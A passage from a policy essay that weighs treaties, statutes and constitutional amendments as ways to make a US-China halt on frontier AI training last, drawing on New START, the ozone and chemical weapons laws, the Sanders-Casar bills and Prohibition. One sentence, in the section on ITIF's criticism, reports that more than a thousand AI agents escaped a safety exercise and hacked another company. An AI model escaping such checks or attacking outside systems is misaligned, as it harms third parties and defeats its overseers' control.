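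The best-known result is that a typical agreement from 1982 had a 15 percent chance of breaking down by 2012 if it was a treaty, and a 50 percent chance if it was an executive agreement. These figures slightly exaggerate the gap because they appear to be cumulative hazards, which add up the risk over the whole period and exceed the true probability when the risk is large. The gap is still big in the survival curves from the same model, which give 14 percent for treaties and 40 percent for executive agreements.

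The "typical" agreement is a defence agreement with Mexico that Ronald Reagan signed. Nyarko controlled for the president who signed each agreement, its subject and the partner country. Treaties lasted longer in every version of the model, including those that also controlled for divided government and for how easily the president could get legislation through the Senate.

Nyarko's comparison group mixes sole executive agreements with congressional-executive ones, because he counted any agreement without a Senate treaty number as executive. To check whether the sole agreements were driving the result, he assumed that they were the shortest-lived executive agreements and removed up to a tenth of the sample. Treaties still lasted longer. But most of the remaining agreements rested on broad permissions that Congress had given in advance, and very few had gone to Congress as finished texts. The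 study is therefore strong evidence that treaties outlast executive agreements in general, but weak evidence that they outlast the kind Hathaway recommends.

The data exclude political commitments because *Treaties in Force* lists only binding agreements. The Iran deal (JCPOA) would have been left out even if the study had continued to 2015, so Nyarko's figures cannot show how much longer the deal would have lasted as a treaty.

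The sample also contains few agreements that resemble a halt. Only 5 percent of the agreements, about 400, were treaties, and many of those dealt with matters such as extradition and tax. Among defence agreements, 1 percent were treaties.

### Why treaties might last longer anyway

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko did not control for how long the parties meant each agreement to last. Many of the executive agreements in the sample covered sales of surplus American crops to poorer countries for a few years at a time. When one expired, the two governments often signed another with new quantities and prices. Nyarko's method counts each expired agreement as having ended, even though the cooperation continued. He defends this by arguing that governments may choose a short term because they don't trust each other to keep a longer commitment. This is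 probably true of some agreements but not others.

Koremenos argues that a short agreement can be a more serious commitment than one with no end date. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 set export quotas to keep prices up. African producers expected to grow quickly and would not have accepted permanent quotas, while Brazil and Colombia wanted to protect their large shares. A fixed term allowed them all to sign, and they changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. By 1983, Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 percent. The UN convention against racial discrimination has no end date and the United States has stayed in it, but Koremenos thinks it required much less of the country than the coffee quotas did.

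Koremenos tested the more general idea on a random sample of 234 agreements from around the world. Governments tended to choose fixed terms when they were uncertain about how conditions would change. Among the 76 agreements that included the United States, executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to have both features. An AI halt would involve a great deal of uncertainty about algorithms, chips and the progress of safety research. If she is right, the two governments might do better with a series of shorter agreements, although each renewal would give a later government a chance to end the halt.

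Swaine (2019) notes in *Samsons or Methuselahs?* that *Treaties in Force* also does not record why an agreement ended. The United States may have withdrawn, the other country may have withdrawn, or the two may have replaced the agreement with a better one. Only the first is good evidence about American reliability. The list also includes agreements that everyone has stopped using or that a party is violating. Swaine considers the result useful evidence that theories must now explain, but he warns against treating an agreement's long life as proof that the promise was reliable.

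He also doubts that foreign governments care as much about the treaty form as Martin's model requires. The usual examples are SALT II, a 1979 arms control treaty with the Soviet Union, and the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT), which George W. Bush signed with Russia in 2002. In both cases, American senators insisted on a treaty. Russia wanted a binding agreement in 2002 but did not demand a Senate vote. However, both cases predate the American exit from the JCPOA. Iran later asked for a guarantee against another withdrawal, so at least one government had begun to worry about what the next president could undo, and Chinese negotiators would know that history.

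The hardest problem is that presidents and senators choose which agreements become treaties, and they may choose the ones that would have lasted anyway. Nyarko's controls deal with part of this by, for instance, keeping a decades-long tax treaty from being compared directly with a short crop sale. But they can't show whether a particular tax agreement became a treaty because both parties already supported it.

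In an earlier draft, Nyarko tried to test whether treaties lasted longer than executive agreements because the Senate vote was hard to win. If so, their advantage should have been larger when the president had weak support in the Senate, and it was slightly larger. A treaty's yearly risk of ending was about 27 percent of an executive agreement's when the president's support was weak and 31 percent when it was strong. Nyarko called this evidence preliminary, partly because no president in the period had enough support to pass a treaty without the other party.

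The selection effect matters less to China than to an American president choosing what form the agreement should take. If a Senate vote only shows how much support a halt already has, and does nothing to make it last, China would still learn from a 75–25 vote that the halt was likely to survive the next election. But in that case the president could not make an unpopular halt last by calling it a treaty, and might lose it altogether by sending it to the Senate.

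### New START and the limits of a ratified treaty

The New START treaty shows what Senate approval can and can't protect. It limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and provided for inspections. The Senate approved it 71–26 in December 2010, with 13 of the 42 Republicans in favor. To win Republican votes, the Obama administration promised to spend about $85 billion over ten years on the country's nuclear weapons complex.

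New START was to last ten years, and the US and Russian presidents could extend it once, by up to five. Trump left office in January 2021 without extending it. Biden and Vladimir Putin extended it two weeks later, two days before it was due to expire. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The text allowed no second extension, so the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a president withdrawing from it or the Senate voting.

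In Nyarko's data, an expiry like this would count as a breakdown. Koremenos would more likely call it a success, because the treaty ran for the full fifteen years its text allowed and outlasted three changes of president. Both descriptions are partly right for a halt. Fifteen years would be far longer than the JCPOA lasted, but a halt with a fixed term could end while frontier AI was still dangerous, and supporters would then need 67 votes again. A halt with no end date would avoid that but would probably lose some senators at the start, as the permanent test ban did.

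A treaty approved by a large Senate majority does not always last. In 1988 the Senate approved a treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles by 93–5, and the United States withdrew from it in 2019.

### How a halt might fare in today's Senate

The 2024 elections gave Republicans 53 Senate seats and the Democratic caucus, which includes independents, 47. To reach 67 votes, a halt treaty would need 20 Republicans if the whole Democratic caucus supported it, or 14 members of that caucus if every Republican did. The November 2026 elections may shift these numbers by a few when the new senators take their seats in January 2027, but neither party will be close to 67.

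The three earlier votes give a rough idea of how likely twenty Republicans would be to vote for a halt treaty. The table applies the share of Republicans who supported each earlier treaty to a Senate with 53 Republicans, and assumes that all 47 Democrats and independents vote in favor.

| Treaty | Republicans in favor at the time | Projected votes for a halt | Compared with 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
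| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 29 of 55 (53%) | 75 | 8 more than needed |
| New START, 2010 | 13 of 42 (31%) | 63 | 4 too few |
| Test-ban treaty, 1999 | 4 of 54 (7%) | 51 | 16 too few |

So a halt would have to do better among Republicans than New START did, and even that assumes every Democrat would vote for it, which is unlikely for a measure that would restrict a large American industry. However, Democratic presidents sent all three treaties to the Senate. Republican presidents have found it much easier to get arms control through the Senate, probably because their own party trusts them more and Democrats tend to favor such treaties anyway. The 1988 missile treaty was Reagan's, and the Senate approved SORT, George W. Bush's treaty with Russia, by 95–0. A halt would have the best chance of reaching 67 votes if a Republican president negotiated it.

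Senators have not yet voted on anything like a halt. In July 2025 they voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, so there is some agreement across the parties that governments should be free to regulate AI, but much less support would be needed for that than for stopping the most advanced training. Many senators would probably need to see a serious accident, or strong evidence that one was close, before voting for a halt.

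Even then the Senate might be slow. It approved the Chemical Weapons Convention nearly three and a half years after Clinton submitted it. During a delay like that, the two countries would need another way to stop companies from training larger models.

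## The case for a ban written into ordinary statute

Even if the Senate approved a treaty with 67 votes, an American company could still be free to train a larger model. US courts enforce a treaty against a company only if the treaty is **self-executing**, meaning that its makers intended courts to apply it directly, or if Congress has passed a statute implementing it.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder without telling him he could ask the Mexican consulate for help. A treaty the United States ratified in 1969 required Texas to tell him. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that American courts had to review the convictions and sentences of Medellín and fifty other Mexicans. The United States had agreed in the UN Charter to comply with that court's decisions, and President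 George W. Bush told state courts to carry out the ruling.

The Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor Bush's instruction bound Texas. The justices read the Charter's phrase "undertakes to comply" as a promise that Congress and the president would act later. Only Congress could turn such a promise into domestic law. It never did, and Texas executed Medellín in August 2008.

A halt treaty would probably contain many promises of this kind. In the MIRI draft, for example, states agree to prohibit large training runs, so each state would still have to pass its own prohibition. Drafters could instead word the limit on training runs as a direct rule for companies, and the Senate could declare that courts should apply it. Congress would still have to provide the penalties and the money, which no treaty can supply by itself.

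A halt therefore needs a statute in any case. Supporters of the statutory route think the statute should also be the main protection against later governments, because a president cannot repeal it.

### The votes needed for repeal

Suppose that in 2028 the Senate approves the treaty and Congress bans training runs above the cap. A president who takes office in 2033 gives twelve months' notice and withdraws from the treaty in 2034. China can no longer hold the United States to it, but an American company that exceeds the cap still commits a crime.

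The president can make the training legal only if both houses pass a bill. In the Senate, opponents can normally filibuster a bill, prolonging debate until 60 senators vote to end it. So 41 senators could keep the ban in place even if the president, the House and the other 59 senators all wanted it repealed.

| Who still supports the ban | Number needed to block repeal |
|---|---|
| Senators, with the filibuster | 41 of 100 |
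| Senators, without the filibuster | 51, or 50 if the vice-president agrees with them |
| House members | 218 of 435 |
| The president and some members of one house | 34 senators or 146 House members |

Judges are also slow to conclude that Congress has overridden an international agreement without saying so. They try to reconcile a new statute with existing agreements, according to the American Society of International Law's *International Agreements and U.S. Law*. So a later, vaguely worded act to promote American AI would probably leave the ban in place while the treaty was in force.

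The drafters would have to avoid making the ban depend on membership in the treaty. The 1993 act that implemented the North American Free Trade Agreement provided that its main sections would stop applying to any country that was no longer a member. If Congress copied that clause into an AI ban, a president who withdrew from the treaty would also end the ban.

### The chemical weapons act

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a natural model for a halt because it restricts private companies and requires them to admit foreign inspectors. When the Senate approved it in April 1997, no statute applied it to American industry. Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in October 1998, as part of a large spending bill. The Commerce Department issued detailed rules at the end of 1999. Inspectors first visited private American plants in May 2000, so the United States had belonged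 to the convention for three years before it could fully carry it out.

The 1998 act makes it a crime for anyone to develop, produce, acquire, possess or use a chemical weapon. Courts can sentence offenders to any number of years in prison, or to life imprisonment or death if someone dies. They can also impose civil fines of up to $100,000 for each violation. Companies that handle certain chemicals must keep records and report to the government.

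If a site's owner refuses a routine inspection, officials need an administrative warrant, which a judge can grant without evidence of wrongdoing. For a short-notice challenge inspection, they need a criminal warrant based on probable cause. That could be a problem for an AI halt, because officials might know only that a building had started using much more electricity, and they would have to persuade a judge within the 24 hours that the MIRI draft allows.

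The act also lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention has no such exception. Senators would probably want a similar clause to protect military computing clusters, and China could then pass one of its own.

The act defined a chemical weapon so broadly that it led to an odd prosecution, which the Supreme Court reviewed in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered a friend's child. She spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and door handle at least 24 times, and the friend suffered a minor burn on one thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and she received six years in prison.

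All nine justices ruled for Bond. Six held that the act did not cover an ordinary local assault because Congress had not clearly said that it did. The other three thought the act did cover her but that Congress had no power to punish her in this way.

An AI ban could avoid the first problem by setting a numerical limit, because a court would find it much harder to narrow a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP than a ban on "dangerous AI". Congress should be equally explicit about what an agency may do, because the Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that agencies need clear authority to decide questions of great economic importance.

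The second problem is where Congress gets its power to pass the ban. Under *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), Congress may carry out a valid treaty with laws it could not otherwise pass. A ban that relied on this power alone would be in doubt if the Supreme Court overruled the decision or a president withdrew from the treaty. But Congress can also regulate interstate commerce, which easily covers companies that buy chips and sell AI models across the country. A ban based on that power would not need a treaty.

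The 1998 act is still in force, even after the government finished destroying the American chemical weapons stockpile in July 2023. This is fairly weak evidence that a statutory ban on AI would last. Hardly any American business wanted to make chemical weapons, so no industry had a reason to seek the act's repeal, whereas several of the country's most valuable companies would want an AI ban repealed.

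### The ozone laws

The ozone laws are a harder test because they restricted products that companies sold in large quantities. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol 83–0 in March 1988. In 1990, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to add Title VI, which set American deadlines for ending production of the main ozone-depleting chemicals. The deadline for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and air conditioners, was 2000. Since these duties come from a statute, they would continue even if a president withdrew from the protocol.

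Congress made Title VI easier to tighten than to loosen. If Title VI and the protocol conflict, the stricter rule applies, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must speed up the American schedule if the protocol's members speed up theirs. When scientists found that the ozone layer was thinning faster than expected, the agency moved the CFC deadline up to the end of 1995 without a new act of Congress. The agency has no general power to postpone the deadlines.

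An AI ban could work the same way. Congress could write a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP into the statute and let an agency lower it, while raising it would take a new law. Most adjustments would probably be downward, to keep up with better algorithms. However, an agency under a president who disliked the halt could leave the ceiling alone, and the halt would get weaker every year.

The halt's international technical body could not lower the American cap by itself. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's members are not law that American courts can enforce, partly because it doubted that Congress could hand lawmaking to an international body. An agency would have to adopt each new cap under powers from Congress, so an urgent change might take effect in China sooner than in the United States.

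In 1995, after Republicans had won both houses of Congress, House majority whip Tom DeLay introduced a bill to repeal the ozone provisions in Title VI. Another Republican, John Doolittle, introduced one to delay the CFC deadline to 2000. Neither bill reached a floor vote. By then chemical companies had invested heavily in substitutes and had little reason to want the old products back. AI companies have no obvious substitute for larger models, so Congress could not count on them to come to accept a ban in the same way.

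Congress later passed an ozone-related statute before the Senate voted on the matching treaty. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that do little harm to the ozone layer but warm the climate. Trump never sent the amendment to the Senate, but in December 2020 he signed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which cuts American production and consumption of HFCs by 85 percent by 2036. The Senate approved the amendment 69–27 in September 2022, with 21 Republicans in favor. By then the AIM Act already required companies to make the cuts, so senators could approve the treaty without imposing much new regulation.

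Congress could follow the same order for a halt, passing a statute to stop the largest training runs while the Senate considered the treaty. Congress can legislate quickly after a shock. The Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance powers, became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Congress, in the AIM Act, had given the EPA too much freedom in dividing up the remaining HFC allowances. In October the EPA, by then under Trump, proposed giving supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses and some other businesses extra time to install equipment that uses more climate-damaging refrigerants. The proposal did not change the overall HFC cuts, because Congress had written those into the act. A president who disliked an AI ban could likewise weaken whatever parts of it Congress had left to an agency.

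### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed a statute that would achieve part of what a halt would. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

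*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plans, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers any system that could match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers any system able to plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

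The bill they published on 23 September had a narrower first definition, requiring a system to beat people at most tasks (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). OpenAI had released a new model, Astra, on the day Sanders announced the plan, and the company's president said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence. A ban on systems that only matched people across many tasks might therefore have covered a product already on sale.

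Even the narrower definition would be difficult to apply in a criminal court. Developers often cannot know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, and the Constitution requires criminal laws to give people fair notice of what is illegal. The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Many existing models can deceive people to some degree, so the regulator would have to decide how capable of deception a model must be before the ban applies.

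The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. A separate pause would stop work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, ten times the cap in the MIRI draft. The pause would end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, developers of advanced AI would need a charter from the department. They would have to submit plans before starting development and get approval before releasing a system to the public. The department would also monitor existing systems and oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

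People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to twenty years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and the new department would work with the State Department on them. Congress can't do much more, because, as Mulligan notes, the Supreme Court considers the power to negotiate treaties the president's alone. A president who opposed an agreement could hold a few meetings and do nothing more. In the week that Sanders and Casar published the bill, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever won the race to superintelligence "wins".

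Repealing the permanent ban would take an ordinary act of Congress, and the sponsors' summary contains nothing that would raise the number of votes required. The pause would be much easier to end. A new president could appoint a secretary who staffed the department, issued weak rules and let large training runs resume without Congress voting on the pause. Its drafters could make the pause harder to end by requiring Congress to approve the department's first set of rules.

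Some employees at leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants an enforceable deal between the United States and China, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for a "more measured approach" instead of endorsing the ban.

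The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that generally favors innovation over regulation, called the ban "a profound mistake" (ITIF 2026). Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that advanced AI already brings benefits in medicine, science and productivity, while many of the worst risks remain speculative. He would strengthen safety research and testing alongside development. The risks had become somewhat less speculative by then, since more than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped a safety exercise that summer and hacked another company. But that incident was much less serious than the catastrophes the bill's supporters fear.

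Castro also argued that China would keep developing advanced AI, so the ban would give Beijing a lead without removing the danger. This is a strong objection to a unilateral U.S. ban, and Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry opposed a mandatory pause for that reason. It is much weaker against a statute that carries out an agreement with China. Congress could also pass a ban that would take effect only when the president certified that China had adopted a comparable one. This would give Chinese negotiators evidence that the United States could carry out its side of an agreement, but a president who disliked the ban could refuse to make the certification.

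### The data centre moratorium

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March as S. 4214, would restrict buildings instead of models, stopping all construction and upgrading of AI data centres from the day it became law. It would cover any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site of more than 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack.

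The moratorium would let companies keep training models in their existing data centres, so it would not be a halt in MIRI's sense. The bill contains no criminal penalties, but the Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance.

The conditions for ending the moratorium are unusually demanding. Congress would have to pass one or more laws that required federal approval of AI products before release, prevented AI from displacing workers and shared the industry's wealth with the public. Those laws would also have to ensure that new data centres did not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, received no subsidies, created union jobs and had the consent of nearby communities. One of the laws would have to state explicitly that it ends the moratorium.

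This would protect the moratorium from the executive branch better than the superintelligence bill protects its pause, because no official could end the moratorium by issuing rules. The moratorium would also continue if Congress did nothing. But it would not bind a later Congress, which could repeal it in one sentence, regardless of its conditions.

Congress has already ignored a stricter restriction of this kind. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created a board to limit Medicare spending. It allowed Congress to abolish the board only by a resolution introduced in January 2017 and passed by three fifths of each house before the middle of August. Congress missed that deadline and abolished the board anyway in February 2018, in an ordinary budget bill. The House passed that bill 240–186, 21 votes short of three fifths of its members.

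S. 4214 would also pressure other countries. The Commerce Department would have to ban exports of chips and computers for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws on AI safety, workers and the environment. Since the United States would not yet have those laws, it is hard to see which countries would qualify at first. American allies would lose access along with China, which might make them less willing to help enforce a halt.

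Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF, argued in *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up* (2026) that the bill's method did not fit its aims. Omaar wrote that a bill concerned with AI safety would focus on testing models and requiring transparency, and one concerned with electricity costs would change how utilities set their rates. This criticism is fair to the conditions for lifting the moratorium, several of which have little to do with dangerous AI. It is less fair to the moratorium itself, because limiting computing power is one of the few ways to slow frontier development that inspectors can easily check.

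The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 25 March and had made no further progress by the end of May, according to congress.wiki. Portuondo and Davidson (2026), in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez to unveil data center moratorium bill*, had judged it unlikely to advance in the current Congress. That Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed lapses then. The sponsors of both AI bills would have to reintroduce them.

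### What a hostile majority could do

The obvious objection to relying on a statute is that a later majority can repeal it. Every newly elected president since Bill Clinton has started with his own party in control of both houses, at least briefly. A candidate who won the White House by promising to restart AI development would probably have enough allies in Congress to attempt a repeal.

The filibuster is the main reason they might fail. Since the 1970s, a party has held sixty Senate seats only once, for a few months in 2009 and 2010. But senators can end the filibuster by a simple majority. Democrats ended it for most nominations in 2013, and Republicans ended it for Supreme Court nominations in 2017. In January 2022, 48 Democrats voted to weaken it for a voting-rights bill, two fewer than they needed. During the government shutdown in the autumn of 2025, Trump urged Republican senators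 to abolish it, and their leader, John Thune, refused. Presidents and senators of both parties have now tried to weaken or end the filibuster, so it would be rash to assume that it will last another twenty years.

A Senate majority can also get around the sixty-vote requirement through reconciliation, a procedure for passing changes to taxes and spending. In 2017 Republicans used it to cut the tax penalty for not having health insurance to zero, which left the legal requirement in place but with no penalty for breaking it. A majority probably could not use reconciliation to repeal a criminal ban on training, because the Senate's rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is incidental, but it could probably remove the inspectors' funding or reduce the fines.

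The Congressional Review Act is another way around the filibuster. It lets both houses cancel a recent agency rule by simple majorities, with the president's signature, and prevents the agency from issuing a similar rule later. New majorities used it in 2017 and 2025 against rules from the previous president's last months. If an agency lowered the training cap shortly before an election, the next Congress could undo the change and make it hard to repeat. This is another reason to put the most important limits in the statute itself.

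Even without the filibuster, repeal could fail. In July 2017 a Republican bill to undo much of the Affordable Care Act needed only a simple majority in the Senate, where Republicans held 52 seats. It failed 49–51 because three Republicans voted against it. Senators knew that millions of their constituents would lose their insurance if the bill passed.

Legislators can also repeal a law quickly if voters notice its drawbacks more than its benefits. In 1988, the House passed an expansion of Medicare by 328–72. Many older Americans objected to the new charges that paid for it, and the following year the House voted 360–66 to repeal it. An AI ban could be vulnerable in the same way, because voters would notice the missing products but could not see a disaster the ban had prevented.

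The filibuster would also make a ban harder to pass. Supporters with 55 votes might be tempted to abolish it and pass the ban by a simple majority, but their opponents would then need only a simple majority to repeal the ban.

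## The case for a constitutional provision

If a later Senate abolished the filibuster, a party that controlled Congress and the White House could repeal a statutory AI ban by a bare majority. A ban in a constitutional amendment would outrank every statute and treaty, and only another amendment could repeal it.

An amendment could also restrain the government itself. The Eighteenth Amendment, which banned the alcohol trade from 1920 to 1933, applied to private businesses, legislatures, courts and public officials, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Eighteenth Amendment and National Prohibition, Part 6* (2023). It invalidated conflicting laws without further legislation. A similar ban on AI would make a secret training run at the Pentagon unconstitutional even if the president had ordered it, although somebody would have to discover the run before a court could act.

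### The votes to adopt and repeal an amendment

Article V of the Constitution sets the same requirements for adopting an amendment and for repealing one. The table assumes that every member of Congress votes.

| Step | Votes needed | Votes that can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Senate proposes | 67 of 100 | 34 |
| House proposes | 290 of 435 | 146 |
| States ratify | 38 of 50 | 13 |

The president cannot veto a constitutional amendment at any stage. Legislatures in 34 states can also require Congress to call a convention to propose amendments, though this has never happened. 38 states would still have to ratify any amendment the convention proposed.

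Once an AI ban was in the Constitution, 13 states could block its repeal even if the other 37 wanted it. The 13 least populous states have less than 5 percent of the country's people. Ratification by a state legislature normally requires approval by both chambers, so supporters of the ban would need to hold only one chamber in each of 13 states.

Thirteen states could also block the ban at the start by refusing to ratify it. In March 1971 Congress proposed lowering the voting age to 18, the most recent proposal for an amendment that the states have ratified. They took about three months, because hardly anyone objected. A year later Congress proposed the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have barred sex discrimination. By 1977, 35 of the required 38 states had ratified it, but it missed its deadline. An AI ban would face much more organised opposition than the voting-age amendment did.

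### How Prohibition entered the Constitution

The United States has used its Constitution to ban an industry only once since it abolished slavery. Congress proposed the Eighteenth Amendment on 18 December 1917, and the thirty-sixth of the 48 states ratified it on 16 January 1919, according to the Constitution Annotated (2022). The amendment banned making, selling or transporting "intoxicating liquors" as drinks, starting one year after ratification. Forty-six states eventually ratified it.

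Campaigners had sought a ban on alcohol for a century, but the First World War gave them new arguments. The Federal Judicial Center's *Prohibition in the Federal Courts* recounts that brewers used grain the troops needed and that many brewers were German-American. The fighting had been over for two months when the last necessary state ratified the Eighteenth Amendment. An AI amendment would probably need a shock of similar size, and it too might take effect after the alarm had passed.

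The amendment neither defined "intoxicating" nor set any penalties. Congress did both in the Volstead Act of October 1919, which it passed over Woodrow Wilson's veto. The act's limit was 0.5 percent alcohol, so it covered even weak beer. During the war the army had used a limit of 1.4 percent, and Wilson had let brewers go up to 2.75 percent.

The Supreme Court upheld the amendment and the act in 1920. Two years later it reversed a lower court's ruling that an 1871 treaty with Britain protected a Canadian distillery's right to ship whisky across the United States to Mexico. The Volstead Act alone could have displaced the older treaty under the later-in-time rule. But because of the amendment, the president and the Senate could not have restored the distillery's right by making a new treaty.

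### Weak enforcement

Congress gave the enforcement agencies too little money. Many agents had low pay and little training, and some took bribes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-First Amendment and the End of Prohibition, Part 2* (2023), which draws on the work of a commission that Herbert Hoover set up in 1929. The amendment also allowed the states to enforce the ban, but fewer than half funded any enforcement. Courts could strike down a state law that permitted saloons, but the amendment gave them no practical way to make a legislature hire police.

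Exemptions caused further trouble. The Volstead Act permitted medicinal alcohol, so George Remus, a Chicago lawyer, set up a pharmaceutical business and bought distilleries with large stocks of whisky. He then had his own deliveries hijacked and sold the whisky to bootleggers. He made tens of millions of dollars before going to prison. A ban on AI would need exemptions too, perhaps for medical models or safety research, and some companies would try to pass off forbidden training as permitted work.

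Public support for Prohibition fell through the 1920s as gangs fought over the liquor trade and police raided homes and tapped telephones. Even so, repeal looked almost impossible. In 1930 Morris Sheppard, the Texas senator who had sponsored the Eighteenth Amendment, said repeal had as much chance as a hummingbird had of flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail.

### Repeal in thirteen months

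Franklin Roosevelt won the presidency on 8 November 1932 after promising repeal, which he said would also raise tax revenue during the Depression. The outgoing Congress acted before he took office. The Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-First Amendment and the End of Prohibition, Part 3* (2023) records that the Senate voted 63–23 for a repeal amendment on 16 February 1933 and the House followed by 289–121 four days later.

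Thirteen states could still have blocked repeal, and the temperance lobby remained strong in many state legislatures. But Article V lets Congress choose whether legislatures or conventions ratify an amendment, and Congress chose specially elected state conventions, the only time it has done so. Thirty-seven states held elections for them in 1933. Nearly 21 million people voted, 73 percent of them for repeal, according to EBSCO's *Twenty-first Amendment*. The thirty-sixth convention ratified on 5 December. A future Congress that wanted to repeal an AI ban could use the same method, and control of thirteen state chambers would then do much less to protect the ban.

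Congress loosened the ban before the states finished voting. In March 1933 it passed the Cullen-Harrison Act, which legalised beer and light wine of up to 3.2 percent alcohol by weight (about 4 percent by volume, eight times the Volstead limit). The amendment banned only intoxicating drinks, so the act described these as "nonintoxicating". By 7 April, when the act took effect, 21 states and the District of Columbia had allowed such drinks, according to the University of Illinois Library's *Amendments & Statutes*.

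The repeal of the Eighteenth Amendment also ended most of the law that depended on it. Courts had to dismiss every pending prosecution under the Volstead Act, including cases on appeal, because Congress had lost the power on which those penalties rested (Congressional Research Service's *The Eighteenth Amendment and National Prohibition, Part 7* (2023)). An AI statute that also rested on Congress's power over interstate commerce could survive the repeal of an AI amendment, and opponents would then have to repeal both the amendment and the statute.

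### What Prohibition suggests about an AI ban

Prohibition lasted almost fourteen years, slightly less time than the New START treaty. Constitutional status may have added little protection, though its effect is hard to measure. Congress had the votes to legalise beer in March 1933, and spirits became legal in December, so the amendment delayed full legalisation by perhaps nine months compared with a statute. That estimate could be too low, because opponents in the 1920s may have asked only for weaker beer to be legalised, thinking repeal was hopeless.

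The beer act is the more useful warning for anyone drafting an AI amendment. If the text banned "dangerous AI" and left the definition to Congress, a later majority could declare that a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP was not dangerous. Writing the 10²⁴ cap into the text would prevent that, but lowering the cap as algorithms improved would then take another amendment. An amendment could avoid both problems by copying the ozone laws and setting a ceiling that Congress could lower by statute but never raise. Congress would still decide how much to spend on inspectors.

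The comparison with alcohol fails in several ways. The most important is that inspectors would have far fewer places to watch under an AI ban, because frontier training needs large data centres, while millions of people could make alcohol at home with cheap equipment. Better algorithms could shrink this advantage.

Demand would also differ, because Prohibition took away something much of the public already enjoyed, while the MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models. However, AI companies would keep earning money from those models and could spend it on a campaign for repeal, whereas Prohibition cut brewers and distillers off from most of their legal income.

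Finally, repealing an AI ban could free China to resume training, whereas repealing Prohibition broke no agreement with another country. That risk would give some voters a reason to keep a ban they disliked, though a serious recession might matter more to them, as the Depression did in 1932.

### Austria's nuclear ban

Nuclear technology is a closer match for frontier AI than alcohol is, because both depend on large facilities and other governments care who has them. Several countries have limited nuclear technology in their constitutions, with very different results in Austria, Palau and Belarus.

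Austria had finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf when voters rejected it by 50.5 to 49.5 percent in November 1978. Parliament banned nuclear power by ordinary statute the next month. Twenty-one years later it raised the ban to constitutional rank with the *Bundesverfassungsgesetz für ein atomfreies Österreich* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 1999). The law prohibits making, storing, moving, testing or using nuclear weapons in Austria. It also prohibits building plants that produce energy by nuclear fission and starting up existing ones, including Zwentendorf.

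An Austrian constitutional law normally needs two thirds of the votes in the National Council, the lower house, with at least half the members present. That is much easier to achieve than an amendment under Article V, yet the ban has lasted 27 years. By 1999 Austria had gone without nuclear power for two decades and had no operating plants whose owners might lobby for a change, so constitutional status probably protected a policy that was already secure.

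Even so, a petition called *Energieangebot erweitern* ("expand the energy supply") asks parliament to narrow the ban to the fission of uranium and its products, and to allow the development and operation of other nuclear technologies. An AI ban would face similar pressure if developers found a new way to build capable systems and argued that the old dangers did not apply to it.

### Palau's 75 percent rule

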